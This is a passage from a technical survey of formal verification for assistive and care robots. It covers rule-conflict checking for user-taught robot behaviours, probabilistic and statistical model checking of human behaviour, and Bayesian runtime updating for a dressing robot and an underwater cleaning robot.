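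Before the rule takes effect, a program called the Behaviour Checker compares it with the existing rules. Let P(b) be the set of conditions of rule b, all of which must be true for it to run, and let π(b) be its priority. Koay and colleagues define two kinds of conflict:

- b₁ *overrides* b₂ if P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂) and π(b₁) > π(b₂).
- b₁ *interferes with* b₂ if P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂) and π(b₁) = π(b₂).

In both cases, every condition of b₁ is also a condition of b₂. Whenever b₂ could run, b₁ could run too.

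In their example, an existing rule with priority 30 sends the robot to the kitchen if the fridge door is open. A new rule with priority 10 applies if the fridge door is open and someone is on the sofa, and it sends the robot to the sofa to say that the door is open. The old rule's conditions, {open}, are a subset of the new rule's, {open, sofa}, so the old rule applies whenever the new one does. Because the old rule also has higher priority, it overrides the new one, so the robot goes to the kitchen and the new rule never runs.

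If both rules have priority 10, the robot still goes to the kitchen when nobody is on the sofa. When somebody is on the sofa, it may follow either rule, depending on the order in which the software loads them, so the new rule might run every time, sometimes or never.

Koay and colleagues add a "potential" version of each conflict, in which the subset relation is reversed to P(b₂) ⊆ P(b₁). The blocking rule then has the extra conditions, so it blocks the other rule only when those are also true. With equal priorities, the old fridge rule interferes with the new one, and the new one potentially interferes with the old. For this case, the published table of messages lists only the milder "potentially interferes" label, even though the user's new rule may never run.

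### Twenty people teach the robot

The 20 participants were aged 26 to 69, and eight had programmed robots before. Each came to the Robot House and played a newly hired robot technician, in a white laboratory coat. After teaching the robot three practice rules, they set it up for Ethel, a fictional older woman, following written instructions:

| Task | When | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
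| 1 | The kettle is on, the fridge is open or the microwave is on (three rules) | Go to the kitchen entrance and raise the tray |
| 2 | Ethel is on the sofa | Go to the sofa |
| 3 | The kettle is on | Ask "Are you making tea?" and go to the sofa |
| 4 | The fridge is open | Say that the fridge door is open |

The third task conflicts with the kettle rule from the first, and the fourth conflicts with the fridge rule. Each pair has identical conditions and equal priorities, so both conflicts are interference. The study did not test warnings about overriding, which requires unequal priorities.

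Ten participants had the checker on for the first three tasks and off for the fourth. The other ten had it off for the first three and on for the fourth, so each person faced one conflict with a warning and one without. The warning showed the two rules and the conditions they shared, and let the user change or delete a rule or ignore the problem. Participants also tried out their rules on the physical robot. Without a warning, they had to work out for themselves why it didn't do what they had taught it.

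Participants rated the system from 1 to 5 on two statements about conflicts. For "helped me resolve inconsistencies in the relative's instructions", the average was 4.0 with the checker and 3.3 without it (p < 0.01). For "helped me understand how behaviours can interfere with each other", the average was 4.45 with the checker and 3.8 without it (p < 0.05). On each statement, no participant gave a lower score with the checker, but at least 11 of the 20 gave the same score with and without it. General usability was about 80 out of 100 with the checker and 78 without, so the warnings did not seem to make the system harder to use.

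These ratings show that people found the warnings helpful. They are weaker evidence that people understood the conflicts, because Koay and colleagues don't report how many participants could explain a conflict or fix it correctly. The researchers acknowledge that video recordings of what participants did would have added useful detail.

The two conflicts also need different solutions. A user can resolve the fridge conflict by adding the spoken sentence to the first rule, since the robot can both speak and go to the kitchen. The kettle conflict sends the robot to two places, so somebody has to find out what Ethel's relative wanted. The checker compares conditions and priorities but not actions, and it classifies both conflicts the same way.

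Koay and colleagues found no significant effect of technical background on how much the checker helped. It raised the average score on the statement about understanding by 0.75 among the eight people who had programmed robots and by 0.58 among the twelve who had not. Programmers could still have understood conflicts better than the others, both with and without the checker. With groups this small, the study could also have missed a sizeable difference in how much the checker helped. The result is encouraging for a system meant for residents and carers, but Koay and colleagues call for larger studies, including some with older adults and people with dementia.

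### Why users saw warnings instead of counterexamples

Koay and colleagues chose a simpler comparison of rules over adding the new rule to a NuSMV model and checking the whole robot again, mainly because they did not know how to explain a model checker's output to someone without training. NuSMV's counterexamples list values for the robot's flags, the sensors, the current rule and the current action at every step, and a carer would have to work out which of these mattered. A warning that two rules share the condition "the kettle is on" is much easier to understand, and the checker can compare the rules in under a second.

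Some questions for a model checker have simpler answers. Koay and colleagues suggest checking whether a new rule's conditions can ever be true and whether the rule will run. The second check could use the property G ¬(selected = newRule), which means that the robot never selects the new rule. If the property holds, the user needs to know only that the rule will never run. If it fails, the counterexample is a run in which the robot selects the rule. This is usually what the user wanted, so there is no need to display it. Koay and colleagues say that reporting such results to non-technical users needs more investigation.

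This check would need CRutoN's optional setting for rules of equal priority. By default, the model tries such rules in a fixed order. If two have the same conditions, as in Ethel's kettle conflict, the first always runs in the model and the second never does, although either could run on the robot. The default suited the original rules because no two of them had equivalent conditions. The optional setting covers every tie by adding a case for each possible group of tied rules. With n rules of equal priority there are 2ⁿ − 1 groups, which is 63 for Ethel's six rules and just over a million for 20. TEACHME gives all new rules the same priority, so the check would soon become impractical if a household taught the robot many rules.

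### What comparing the rules leaves out

The Behaviour Checker needs no environment model, so nobody has to show that a model includes everything that happens in the house. If one rule overrides another, the second can never run in any house, whatever the resident does, as long as the robot selects rules as described.

But the checker detects a conflict only if one rule's conditions contain all of the other's, so it misses a conflict in Ethel's instructions. The first task sends the robot to the kitchen entrance when the kettle is on, and the second sends it to the sofa when Ethel sits there. If she switches the kettle on and sits on the sofa while it boils, both rules can run. They have equal priority, but the checker gives no warning because neither {kettle} nor {sofa} is a subset of the other. For the same reason, it misses the case in which endless ringing of the doorbell prevents the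 fridge warning.

The checker also does not account for the meaning of conditions, so it treats "it is between 10 and 11" and "it is morning" as unrelated, even though the first implies the second. Koay and colleagues propose replacing the subset test with a check that the formula F(b₂) → F(b₁) is always true, where F(b) expresses the conditions of rule b. If it is, b₁ can run whenever b₂ can. This test would allow conditions containing "or" and "not", but the software would still need separate definitions of times and places.

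None of these improvements would catch the rule that lowers a full tray. That rule's only condition is that the resident is on the sofa, while the default rule requires the tray to be raised and empty. The tea can spill even if the two rules don't conflict. To find this fault, somebody has to supply a property about the tray and a model in which the tray can be full when the resident sits down.

Two recent systems make parts of this process easier. *BehaVerify* (2026) describes a tool for robots controlled by behaviour trees, which are branching programs that determine what the robot does next. The user writes the tree, its environment and the required properties in one file, and the tool generates a model for a model checker and code for the robot. Someone who changes the tree can check it again without translating it by hand. But the user still has to describe the environment, so a new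 rule that depends on something missing from that description would also need an expert's attention.

*An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (2025) uses a language model to turn a user's request into a robot program, which a compiler then checks. This could make robots easier to instruct, but the guarantee covers the program, not its effects in a house. The paper leaves conditional statements and monitoring of a changing environment to future work, so the framework does not yet handle a request such as "tell me when the fridge door is open".

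## Probabilistic models of the people a robot serves

The Care-O-bot models list things that a resident might do or a sensor might report, but without probabilities, so verifying them doesn't show how often a failure would happen. A model with probabilities can show this, but someone has to measure or guess those probabilities.

### From possible to probable

In a Markov chain, every state has a probability for each state that can follow it. A resident in the kitchen might have a probability of 0.6 of being there an hour later, 0.3 of being in the bedroom and 0.1 of being out. These probabilities depend only on the current state, so if tiredness or a missed meal affects what she does next, the modeller has to include it in the state.

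A Markov decision process combines probabilities with open choices, which have no probabilities assigned to them. Usually the person's moves have probabilities and the robot's are left open. The model checker then calculates the highest or lowest probability of success over every way the robot could choose. A modeller can also leave part of the person's behaviour open if there is no basis for assigning it probabilities.

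In a probabilistic model, some absurd counterexamples have zero probability. In Dixon and colleagues' model, a doorbell that rang for ever could block the fridge warning. If the bell has a 10% chance of stopping in each second, the probability that it is still ringing after a minute is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%, and the probability that it rings for ever is zero, so the modeller no longer needs a fairness assumption about the bell. However, the model also gives a stuck sensor zero probability unless the modeller includes it as a separate event.

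### A patient following a robot along a corridor

In *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020), Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues modelled a hospital robot that leads a patient along a corridor. They wanted to know how likely the patient is to pass out from exhaustion while the robot is moving.

The model consists of three hybrid automata, one each for the robot, its battery and the patient. A hybrid automaton is a state machine in which quantities such as speed or battery charge also change continuously, following a differential equation attached to the current state. The robot can be idle, recharging, speeding up, travelling, slowing down or out of power. The patient can be resting, walking or passed out.

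Fatigue is the only human trait with its own dynamics. On a scale from 0 (fully rested) to 1 (exhausted), it follows 1 − e^(−λt) during a walk and e^(−μt) during a rest, with t in seconds. Lestingi and colleagues set both λ and μ to 0.005. The walking curve never reaches 1, but it passes 0.99 after ln(100)/0.005 ≈ 921 seconds, which fits their limit of about 15 minutes for a non-stop walk.

The modelled patient makes no decisions. They walk when the robot moves and rest when it stops. The randomness comes from the robot, which waits a random time before leaving its idle state. This random wait represents obstacles and other causes of stopping and starting that the model leaves out.

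Lestingi and colleagues used the statistical extension of Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks, to estimate the probability that, within a given time, the patient passes out while the robot is speeding up or travelling. The probability was negligible for the first five minutes and exceeded 90% after two hours.

These figures do not predict what would happen in a hospital, because the modelled corridor is infinitely long and the journey has no destination, so the patient keeps following for as long as the run lasts. At the modelled speed of 65 cm per second, a patient who walks to exhaustion without a break covers about 600 metres. The result does support Lestingi and colleagues' more modest conclusion that the robot's controller should take fatigue into account, for example by stopping when the patient falls behind.

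As printed, the differential equation for fatigue during walking restarts at its steepest point each time the patient sets off. Fatigue rises from 0 to 0.5 in the first 139 seconds. If the patient then pauses briefly and sets off again, the next 139 seconds add almost another 0.5, so the patient is close to exhaustion in under five minutes, much sooner than without the pause. The group's later work uses 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−λt), where F₀ is the fatigue left over from before. With that formula, a brief pause makes almost no difference.

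### How many runs are enough

Statistical model checking treats each random run as a trial that either satisfies the property or doesn't. If the true probability is p, the fraction of successes in n independent runs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of such fractions fall within 1.96 standard deviations of p. For a margin of error d, the number of runs is therefore

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

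The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so that value is the safe choice before any runs. A margin of five percentage points then needs 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385 runs, and halving the margin takes four times as many. The formula doesn't include the size of the model, so the method works on models too large to search exhaustively.

This margin covers only sampling error, the chance variation between one batch of runs and another. In an invented mission, a robot gives a patient four instructions and succeeds only if the patient follows all of them. The modeller assumes that the patient ignores each instruction with probability 0.05, independently of the others, so the model's true success probability is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. With 385 runs the estimate has a margin of about four percentage points, and with a million runs less than a tenth of a point. If the real patient ignores 10% of instructions,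 the real probability is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. The million runs have then produced a very precise estimate that is 16 points too high. (The first BERT 2 handover model had the same problem without any sampling, since PRISM calculated its answer numerically from assumed sensor errors.)

### Predictions compared with simulated missions

In *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions*, Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2021) added a way to turn the automata into robot control code. They tested the code in a 3D simulator, with a real user steering the simulated people. The robot led one person to an item and then followed a doctor to collect some tools. The mission succeeded if it finished within a time limit.

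| Experiment | Time limit | Predicted success | Observed in simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery starts at 30% | 70 s | 90.2–100% | 96.1% |
| Battery starts at 90% | 70 s | 90.2–100% | 94.5% |
| People who tire quickly | 80 s | 90.2–100% | 100% |

All three observed rates fall within the predicted interval, but so would any rate above about 90%. The interval is also too wide for the stated number of runs. Lestingi and colleagues report 389 model runs per experiment. If all of them had succeeded, the lower limit would be 0.05^(1/389), or 99.2%. The published limit is 0.90186, which equals 0.05^(1/29), the limit for 29 successes in 29 runs. Uppaal may have stopped after 29 runs because the interval was already narrow enough. If every model run did succeed, the model's best estimate was 100%. Two of the rates observed in the simulated missions were 3.9 and 5.5 points lower, and the third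 was also 100%.

This comparison mainly tests the translation of the model into code, which was its stated purpose, because the control code came from the model and the simulated people's fatigue followed the same kind of equation. Even so, the average error was 5.35% for fatigue, which depended partly on what the user did, and only 0.13% for battery charge.

Lestingi and colleagues learnt more by provoking failures. In the first experiment, they made the doctor start about 270 seconds late and the battery ran flat, so they suggested starting with more charge. In the third, the second person wandered instead of taking the shortest route and kept walking until exhausted. No change to the model's settings can address this, because the modelled person never strays from the planned path. The researchers call their human model an underapproximation of real behaviour, meaning that it omits some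 real runs.

The predicted probabilities could hardly have revealed either failure, because the property covered only the first 70 or 80 seconds. A battery at 30% charge lasts about 350 seconds, and the person who tired fastest could walk for about 460. A mission could be late within the period covered, but the battery was unlikely to run out and the person was unlikely to become exhausted. This is also why raising the charge to 90% left the prediction unchanged.

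Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real mobile robot in *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications* (2023). They built the test missions from elements that recur in 24 published examples of healthcare robots and calculated confidence intervals for the observed success rates. An operator controlled virtual people where necessary. Such trials can expose errors in the model of the robot and its battery, but a virtual patient provides much less evidence about how real patients behave.

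### Inattentive patients and busy doctors

In 2021 the modelled person could already disobey a command or decide when to start and stop. Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues (2023) added a wider range of mistakes in *Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios*. They covered six of the eight types in Erik Hollnagel's classification of human errors, including delays, omissions and premature actions. The modelled person can now ignore an instruction, act on a whim, take too long over a task, abandon a safety precaution or have an accident. Fatigue makes accidents more likely.

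Each person has a profile that makes particular errors more or less likely. In one mission, the robot takes a patient to a waiting room, follows a doctor to fetch equipment and then leads the patient to treatment. With ordinary profiles, the probability of finishing within 700 seconds was about 80%. It fell to about 55% with an inattentive patient and to about 25% with one prone to accidents.

Lestingi and colleagues say they chose the error rates arbitrarily because they had no real data, and that they wanted to show how the analysis supports design rather than to predict outcomes. The 55% and 25% therefore depend on the error rates they chose for the "Inattentive" and "Critical" profiles. Comparing the two figures does not establish that accidents are a bigger problem than inattention, because the two settings are not on a common scale.

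Applying the same profile to different tasks is more informative. In a mission with two patients, having a busy doctor wait for the robot to bring a medical kit reduced the probability of success only from about 80% to 75%. Having the busy doctor lead the robot to a cupboard and back reduced it far more. A designer could reasonably conclude that the robot should fetch things for busy staff on its own. The size of the benefit is still a guess, but its direction follows from the task, because a doctor who wanders off while waiting doesn't stop the robot from collecting the kit.

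All these figures also combine different kinds of failure. A mission that finishes a minute late lowers the success probability as much as one in which the patient collapses. To find out which kind of failure lowered it, the designer would have to estimate the probability of collapse separately.

### A resident who moves at random

Sometimes a robot cannot satisfy every requirement, and the designer has to decide which to relax. Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues studied this problem using a home robot that serves a person with memory loss, in *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (2016). The home is an open floor of 7 × 7 cells. The person moves at random, which represents erratic behaviour. The robot must reach and serve the person without colliding with them, and recharge when its battery runs low.

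The robot should also move slowly and arrive soon, and it can meet each aim to a greater or lesser degree. Morse and colleagues set six possible speed limits, v ≤ 1 to v ≤ 6, and ten time limits, t ≤ 1 to t ≤ 10, which make 60 pairs. They call one pair a weakening of another if it permits everything the other permits. For example, (v ≤ 5, t ≤ 9) is a weakening of (v ≤ 5, t ≤ 8). Weakening gives the pairs a partial order, in which some pairs cannot be ranked against each other. Neither (v ≤ 4, t ≤ 4) nor (v ≤ 2, t ≤ 6) is a weakening of the other, because the first allows more speed and the second more time.

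For each pair, PRISM calculated the probability of serving the person within the limits. The model fixed the probabilities of the person's movements but left the robot's movements to be chosen. For each starting state considered, PRISM found the choices that gave the highest probability of success, and it reported the lowest of these probabilities. The result is an upper limit on what any controller could guarantee from the worst start. A real controller, which may not know where the person is, could do worse.

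Relaxing a limit cannot reduce this probability, because the robot can still do everything it could do before. A designer can therefore choose an acceptable probability, say 0.9, and look for the strictest pairs that reach it. Once a pair reaches 0.9, the designer doesn't need to check any pair made by relaxing its limits.

The strictest pair, (v ≤ 1, t ≤ 1), was unachievable at every battery level. With more than five units of charge, Morse and colleagues judged three compromises acceptable:

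- a speed limit of 4 and a time limit of 4
- a speed limit of 3 and a time limit of 5
- a speed limit of 2 and a time limit of 6

They preferred the last pair because a slower robot is safer. They graph the probabilities for nine levels of charge, from 25 units down to 1, but don't give a number for "acceptable". When the charge is just above four units, they call only the first two pairs acceptable, so a low battery may rule out the safest option.

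The choice between these pairs may depend more on distance than on the person's habits. If the speed limit is in cells per time step, the three pairs allow the robot to travel 16, 15 and 12 cells. Opposite corners of the grid are 12 moves apart. A robot that can cross the whole floor in time will probably reach the person however they move, so the ranking should stay the same even with a fair amount of error in the assumed movements.

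The probabilities are less reliable. PRISM didn't sample runs, so any error comes from the model rather than from sampling. Morse and colleagues acknowledge that choosing probabilities for the environment takes evidence or expert knowledge, and that inaccuracies carry over into the results. A random walk is a crude model of memory loss. Someone who keeps returning to the same cupboard would be easier to find than the modelled person. The model also leaves out the possibility that the person has gone into the garden.

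### Learning the probabilities from data

In 2021 Lestingi and colleagues planned to revise their human model automatically from records of real missions. In their 2023 study of human error, they still list the lack of such observations as the main limitation. Zheng, Wu and Lin (2018) tried to learn human models directly from data in *POMDP Model Learning for Human Robot Collaboration*. They used a partially observable Markov decision process, in which some states are hidden. For instance, a robot can record where someone is looking but has to infer what they intend. Their method estimates the number of hidden states and a confidence interval for each transition probability. They tested it on data from a driver-assistance system.

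Those intervals matter because a small amount of data leaves a lot of uncertainty about a mission. Suppose a robot gives a patient 100 instructions and the patient ignores 10. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate of ignored instructions is roughly 5% to 18%. In the invented mission with four instructions, the probability of success could be from about 46% to 82%. Only further observations of the patient would narrow that range.

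A learned model can also be too large to check easily. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (2016) describes a method that infers a person's preferences between tasks from their behaviour and combines this model with a model of a robot. For a grid of 8 × 8 cells, the combined model had 16 million states. Generating it took over 20 hours, and calculating the probabilities took another three. Morse and colleagues modelled a person who moved at random on a slightly smaller grid, and each of their checks took less than a minute.

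### Rare failures and different households

Probabilities are most useful when a designer doesn't have time to deal with every failing run. A missed reminder that happens on one day in 20 deserves attention before an equally harmful one that happens on one day in 10,000. Rough estimates may be enough for this ranking, because the two rates differ by a factor of 500 and only a very large error would reverse their order.

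However, a margin of five percentage points is too wide for ranking rare failures. The formula gives about 15,000 runs for estimating a failure rate of one in 1,000 to within half its value. A numerical calculation like PRISM's avoids these runs if the model is small enough. Ranking by probability also ignores severity, and a patient's collapse may deserve attention first even if it is the rarest failure on the list.

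Differences between households are a harder problem than a shortage of runs. Suppose that one resident ignores 2% of instructions and another ignores 18%. A model built from their combined data would use a rate of 10% and predict a 66% chance of success for the mission with four instructions. The actual chances would be 92% for the first resident and 45% for the second. More data from the same two homes would make the 10% estimate more precise, but the prediction would still be wrong for both residents.

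A separate model for each household avoids the averaging, but the designer has no data on a new household when the robot arrives. The designer can check that the robot is acceptable across a range of rates, much as Lestingi and colleagues did with their profiles, but if the range is wide, the robot may have to be more cautious than most households need. Alternatively, the robot can revise the rates as it observes the resident.

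## A dressing robot that updates its model while it works

Someone who needs help with dressing may be stiffer on some days than on others, so a success rate measured in a single set of trials, like BERT 2's, can soon be out of date. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) propose a robot that updates the probabilities in its model as it works and rechecks its requirements with the new values. The model covers one hazard, a garment that snags.

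### A formula instead of a number

A probabilistic model checker normally needs a number for every probability in the model. Parametric model checking leaves some of them as symbols and returns a formula. In an invented example, a robot tries up to three times to pull a sleeve over a resident's hand, and each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The robot can succeed at once, after one failure or after two, so its overall probability of success is

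p + (1 − p)p + (1 − p)²p = 1 − (1 − p)³

If the requirement is 95%, (1 − p)³ can be at most 0.05, so p must be at least about 0.63. The model checker produces the formula once, before anyone uses the robot. After that, checking the requirement with a new value of p takes only arithmetic.

Suppose that 56 of 80 tries succeed. The best estimate of p is 0.7, which gives an overall success rate of 97% and a pass. But the 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.6 to 0.8, so overall success could be between about 94% and 99%. Verification with ranges gives a pass only if every value in the range meets the requirement, and a fail only if none does, so the verdict here is undecided. If tries kept succeeding 70% of the time, it would take nearly 200 of them to bring the whole interval above the 0.63 needed to pass.

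No value of p can correct the assumption that the tries are independent. Suppose that on one day in ten the resident's arm is too stiff for any try to succeed, and on other days each try succeeds with probability 0.78. First tries still succeed about 70% of the time, but the overall success rate is 89% instead of the 97% that independent tries would give. The first BERT 2 model contained the same kind of error about the robot's sensors.

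### The model of a snag

The robot is an arm that helps a person put on a garment such as a jacket. A low-level controller moves the arm, monitors the contact force and responds to what the person says. If the force is too high, the controller asks the person for help through a chatbot, adjusts the arm's path by itself, or abandons the task. If the person reports pain, the controller slows the arm in stages and stops it if necessary.

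Rafiq and colleagues modelled the decisions above this controller as a Markov chain with ten states, but did not formally verify the controller itself. In the model, dressing can lead to completion, a potential snag, or an "undetected escalation", in which a snag gets worse without the robot detecting it. When the robot responds to a snag, it either asks for help or tries to free the garment alone. The snag is then resolved or the robot aborts the task, and in both cases the arm returns to its home position.

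The person has no states of their own in this model. Their behaviour enters only through the probabilities, such as the chance that their help fails. The paper describes nine of these symbols and gives the range of values examined for each:

| Symbol | Probability of | Range |
|---|---|---|
| p2 | Detecting a potential snag | 0–1 |
| p3 | Continuing to monitor an escalation without responding | 0–1 |
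| p4 | Escalation after a detected snag | 0.4–0.9 |
| p5 | Choosing to ask the person for help | 0.5–1 |
| p6 | Choosing to free the garment alone | 0–0.5 |
| p7 | Success when the robot works alone | 0–1 |
| p8 | Failure when the person helps | 0–1 |
| p9 | A failed escalation leading to an abort | 0–0.3 |
| p10 | Returning to the home position | 0.9–1 |

The requirements come from a hazard analysis:

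1. The robot aborts the task with a probability of at most 10%.
2. It completes the dressing with a probability of at least 90%.
3. The expected cost of undetected escalation stays below a set maximum.
4. The probability of resolving snags is as high as possible.
5. The robot completes the dressing within the planned time with a probability of at least 95%.

The fifth requirement makes the second redundant, because a robot that finishes on time in 95% of dressings also finishes eventually in at least 95%. The first requirement has to apply to a single dressing, because its formula, P≤0.1[F abort], sets no time limit and the model resets after the arm returns home. If the reset began another dressing in the same run, a robot that aborted 1% of dressings would have a 63% chance of aborting at least once in 100 dressings, and would fail the requirement.

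The software that produces the formulas can calculate the probability of reaching a state but not an accumulated cost. For the third requirement, Rafiq and colleagues therefore multiply the probability of an undetected escalation by a fixed cost of 10. This gives the exact expected cost if an undetected escalation can occur at most once in a dressing.

### From sensor readings to a decision

While it dresses someone, the robot repeats four steps:

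1. It collects force readings, deviations from the planned path and the person's spoken comments, and keeps a store of recent events.
2. It uses these events to update its estimates of the probabilities, giving more weight to recent ones.
3. It substitutes the new estimates into the stored formulas.
4. It compares the results with thresholds. For example, if the risk of escalation exceeds 0.5, the robot yields more readily to contact or aborts the task. Otherwise it carries on dressing or trying to free the garment.

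Giving more weight to recent events lets the robot adapt when the resident's shoulder gets worse, but it also limits how precise the estimates can become. If each observation counts 10% less than the one after it, the robot's estimate will vary about as much as one based on 19 equally weighted observations, however long the robot is in use. That may be enough for common snags, but a serious event 50 dressings ago would have little effect on the estimate.

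Some of the probabilities are also hard to learn from the robot's own sensors. To estimate how often it detects a snag, the robot needs a count of the snags it missed, but these are not recorded in its store of events. A complaint from the resident could reveal a missed snag. If the resident can't feel the pull or doesn't like to complain, the robot would overestimate how often it detects snags.

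### The evaluation and the trials behind it

To evaluate the method, Rafiq and colleagues calculated the formulas for many combinations of values from the ranges in the table and plotted the results as heat maps. The evaluation involved no person or mannequin. The paper also describes a version of the model for simulation in PRISM, but it simulates moves between the ten states, not cloth or a human body. The heat maps show which probabilities the risks depend on. They don't establish that the robot meets the first or second requirement, and the paper draws no conclusion about either. Four of the nine ranges run from 0 to 1, so they don't rule out any value.

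Physical trials with simulated snags and reports of discomfort tested the low-level controller, but not the ten-state model or the thresholds above it. Rafiq and colleagues write that the controller dealt with these hazards effectively, both with the user's help and on its own, and leave the details to a companion study, *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025).

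The method as described substitutes a single estimate for each symbol, so it would return a pass or a fail even when the data do not determine which is correct, as in the sleeve example.

### Ranges that combine belief and observation

Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, give the model checker ranges instead of single estimates. Their calculation treats regular events differently from events that nobody has yet observed. They apply it to a simulated underwater robot, but it would be the same for a robot in a bedroom.

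For a regular event, an expert supplies an initial rate λ₀ and a weight t₀, which is the amount of observation that the expert's opinion is worth. After n events in an observation period t, the revised estimate is

(t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t)

The estimate starts close to the expert's figure and approaches the observed rate, n/t, as data accumulates. Since experts disagree, Zhao and colleagues allow a range for both λ₀ and t₀ and calculate the lowest and highest estimates that result.

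Suppose experts expect between 0.05 and 0.10 snags per dressing, and their estimate is given the same weight as 10 to 50 observed dressings. The robot then records 6 snags in 20 dressings, a rate of 0.30. The lowest updated estimate is (50 × 0.05 + 6)/(50 + 20), or 0.12, and the highest is (10 × 0.10 + 6)/(10 + 20), or 0.23. After 60 snags in 200 dressings, the range is 0.25 to 0.29. It is closer to the observed rate but still doesn't include it, because the experts were too optimistic. In experiments with different starting beliefs, Zhao and colleagues likewise found that a wrong belief held with high confidence takes more observations to correct.

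An event that hasn't happened yet needs another approach, because n is zero and the estimate depends heavily on the initial belief. The expert gives only statements such as "I am 90% sure that the robot seriously injures someone in at most one dressing in 10,000", rather than a probability for every possible rate. Many ways of assigning those probabilities fit such a statement. The method updates all of them with the fact that the event hasn't occurred, and returns the lowest and highest estimates.

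For the expert who is 90% sure, the lowest estimate is always zero. The formula that Zhao and colleagues derive for the upper limit gives these values:

| Dressings without a serious injury | Upper limit per 10,000 dressings |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 or more | 1.1 |

The limit stops falling at 1.1 in 10,000, which is the expert's figure of 1 in 10,000 divided by 0.9. It goes no lower because the expert's statement leaves open that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, and the method has to allow for that possibility however long the robot goes without an injury.

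The figure in the table is low mostly because of the expert's input. The 3/n rule, which uses only the data, gives an upper bound of 30 in 10,000 for 1,000 dressings without an injury, about 20 times the figure in the table. That is a confidence bound on the true rate, while the method of Zhao and colleagues gives the highest estimate that any of the permitted beliefs would produce. They write that the true rate lies within their interval, but their theorem covers only the estimates, so the true rate can be outside the interval if the expert is wrong.

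### An underwater robot that changes its plan

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that inspects six mooring chains at a floating wind farm and cleans them where necessary. The robot should clean as many chains as possible, but the probability of catastrophic damage must not exceed 5%, and it must not use more energy than it has left.

Before each cleaning attempt, the robot updates its ranges for the rates of successful cleaning, failed cleaning and catastrophic damage. A model checker then calculates ranges for the risk and energy use of each plan, where a plan specifies which of the remaining chains to clean. The robot accepts a plan only if both ranges are entirely within the limits, so it rejects plans that might or might not meet them.

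In the mission that the paper describes in detail, the robot cleaned the third chain on its third attempt. At first every plan was acceptable, and it chose the one that cleaned the most chains. After the first failure that plan was no longer acceptable, and after the second neither were two others. The robot switched plans each time. In another example, three failed attempts left no acceptable plan, so the robot skipped the chain. The ranges had widened with each failure, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to their method treating the cleaning of a chain as a one-off event.

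These runs show that the method can change a robot's decisions in a sensible way. They are weaker evidence that it leads to better decisions, because the paper doesn't compare mission outcomes with those of a robot that uses single estimates. Running the model checker took nearly all of the computing time. The robot had 64 plans to check at the first chain and 32 at the second, and each additional chain would double the number. A dressing robot with someone's arm halfway into a sleeve has less time to wait, so there is good reason to prepare formulas in advance, as Rafiq and colleagues do.

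### Wrong numbers and missing events

Both methods can correct a wrong number in the model. If snags are three times as common as the designer thought, the robot can learn this from enough dressings. But neither adds a new kind of event to the model. Bayesian updating multiplies the initial probability of each possibility by how well it explains the data, so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero. The underwater robot could estimate the rate of catastrophic damage before any had occurred because somebody had already put that event in the model. In the framework of Zhao and colleagues, people typically build the structure of the model once, before the robot starts operating.

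The snag model leaves out many events that its designers could have known about. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021), whose hazard analysis informed the model, lists 41 hazards caused by user errors and 105 caused by robot errors. They include a user who loses their balance, moves suddenly or changes their mind, and a second person who gets in the robot's way. The snag model has no state for any of these. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge that their own list is also incomplete, because it doesn't cover injuries to pets or relatives near the robot.

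An event missing from the model can still change the robot's estimates if the sensors register it as one the model includes. Suppose the cloth snags in 10% of dressings and the robot frees it alone 87% of the time. The resident then gets a dog, which tugs at the sleeve in another 5% of dressings. The force sensors register each tug as a snag, but adjusting the arm's path never stops the tugging. The robot's estimate of the snag rate rises to 15%, and its estimate of how often it can free the garment falls to 58%. Both estimates match the sensor records and may even predict how many dressings will fail. But the robot can only respond to them by asking for help more often, yielding more or giving up sooner. It can't work out that someone should keep the dog in another room, because its model doesn't include a dog.

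Other events missing from the model do not change the numbers. If the resident feels faint and sways without pulling on the garment or speaking, the robot records an ordinary dressing. A runtime monitor is needed to detect events outside the model, and it can detect them only if the robot has a sensor that responds to them.

People can widen the model to include more events. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) describes a dressing robot with four linked models. One calculates the probability that the robot picks up the garment within 90 seconds. Two more cover a camera-style perception system that classifies the user as "ok" or "not ok" and the software that configures it. The fourth covers the dressing itself. These models include the robot failing to pick up the garment, which the snag model doesn't, because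 somebody wrote a model of that event. Test data then supply the parameter values.

At best, this wider model would register a resident who loses her balance as "not ok". The robot could then only choose to dress her slowly or quickly, and neither would help. A modeller could add a general "something else" event that makes the robot stop, but Delgado Bellamy and colleagues warn that an emergency stop can itself harm someone whom a robot is dressing or helping to balance. In the snag model, an abort has a fixed cost of 5, half that of an undetected escalation, and the arm then returns to its home position. The model has no state for a resident left standing with one arm in a sleeve.

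## Robots that check their assumptions during operation

A runtime monitor is software that checks a robot while it runs and reports when a property or an assumption no longer holds. It could alert the dressing robot to events outside its model. A monitor can report that the current run has left the model, but it can't prove that every real run is a run of the model (R ⊆ M). Much of the recent work concerns robots for nuclear sites, and none of the trials discussed below took place in a home.

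### Turning an assumption into a monitor

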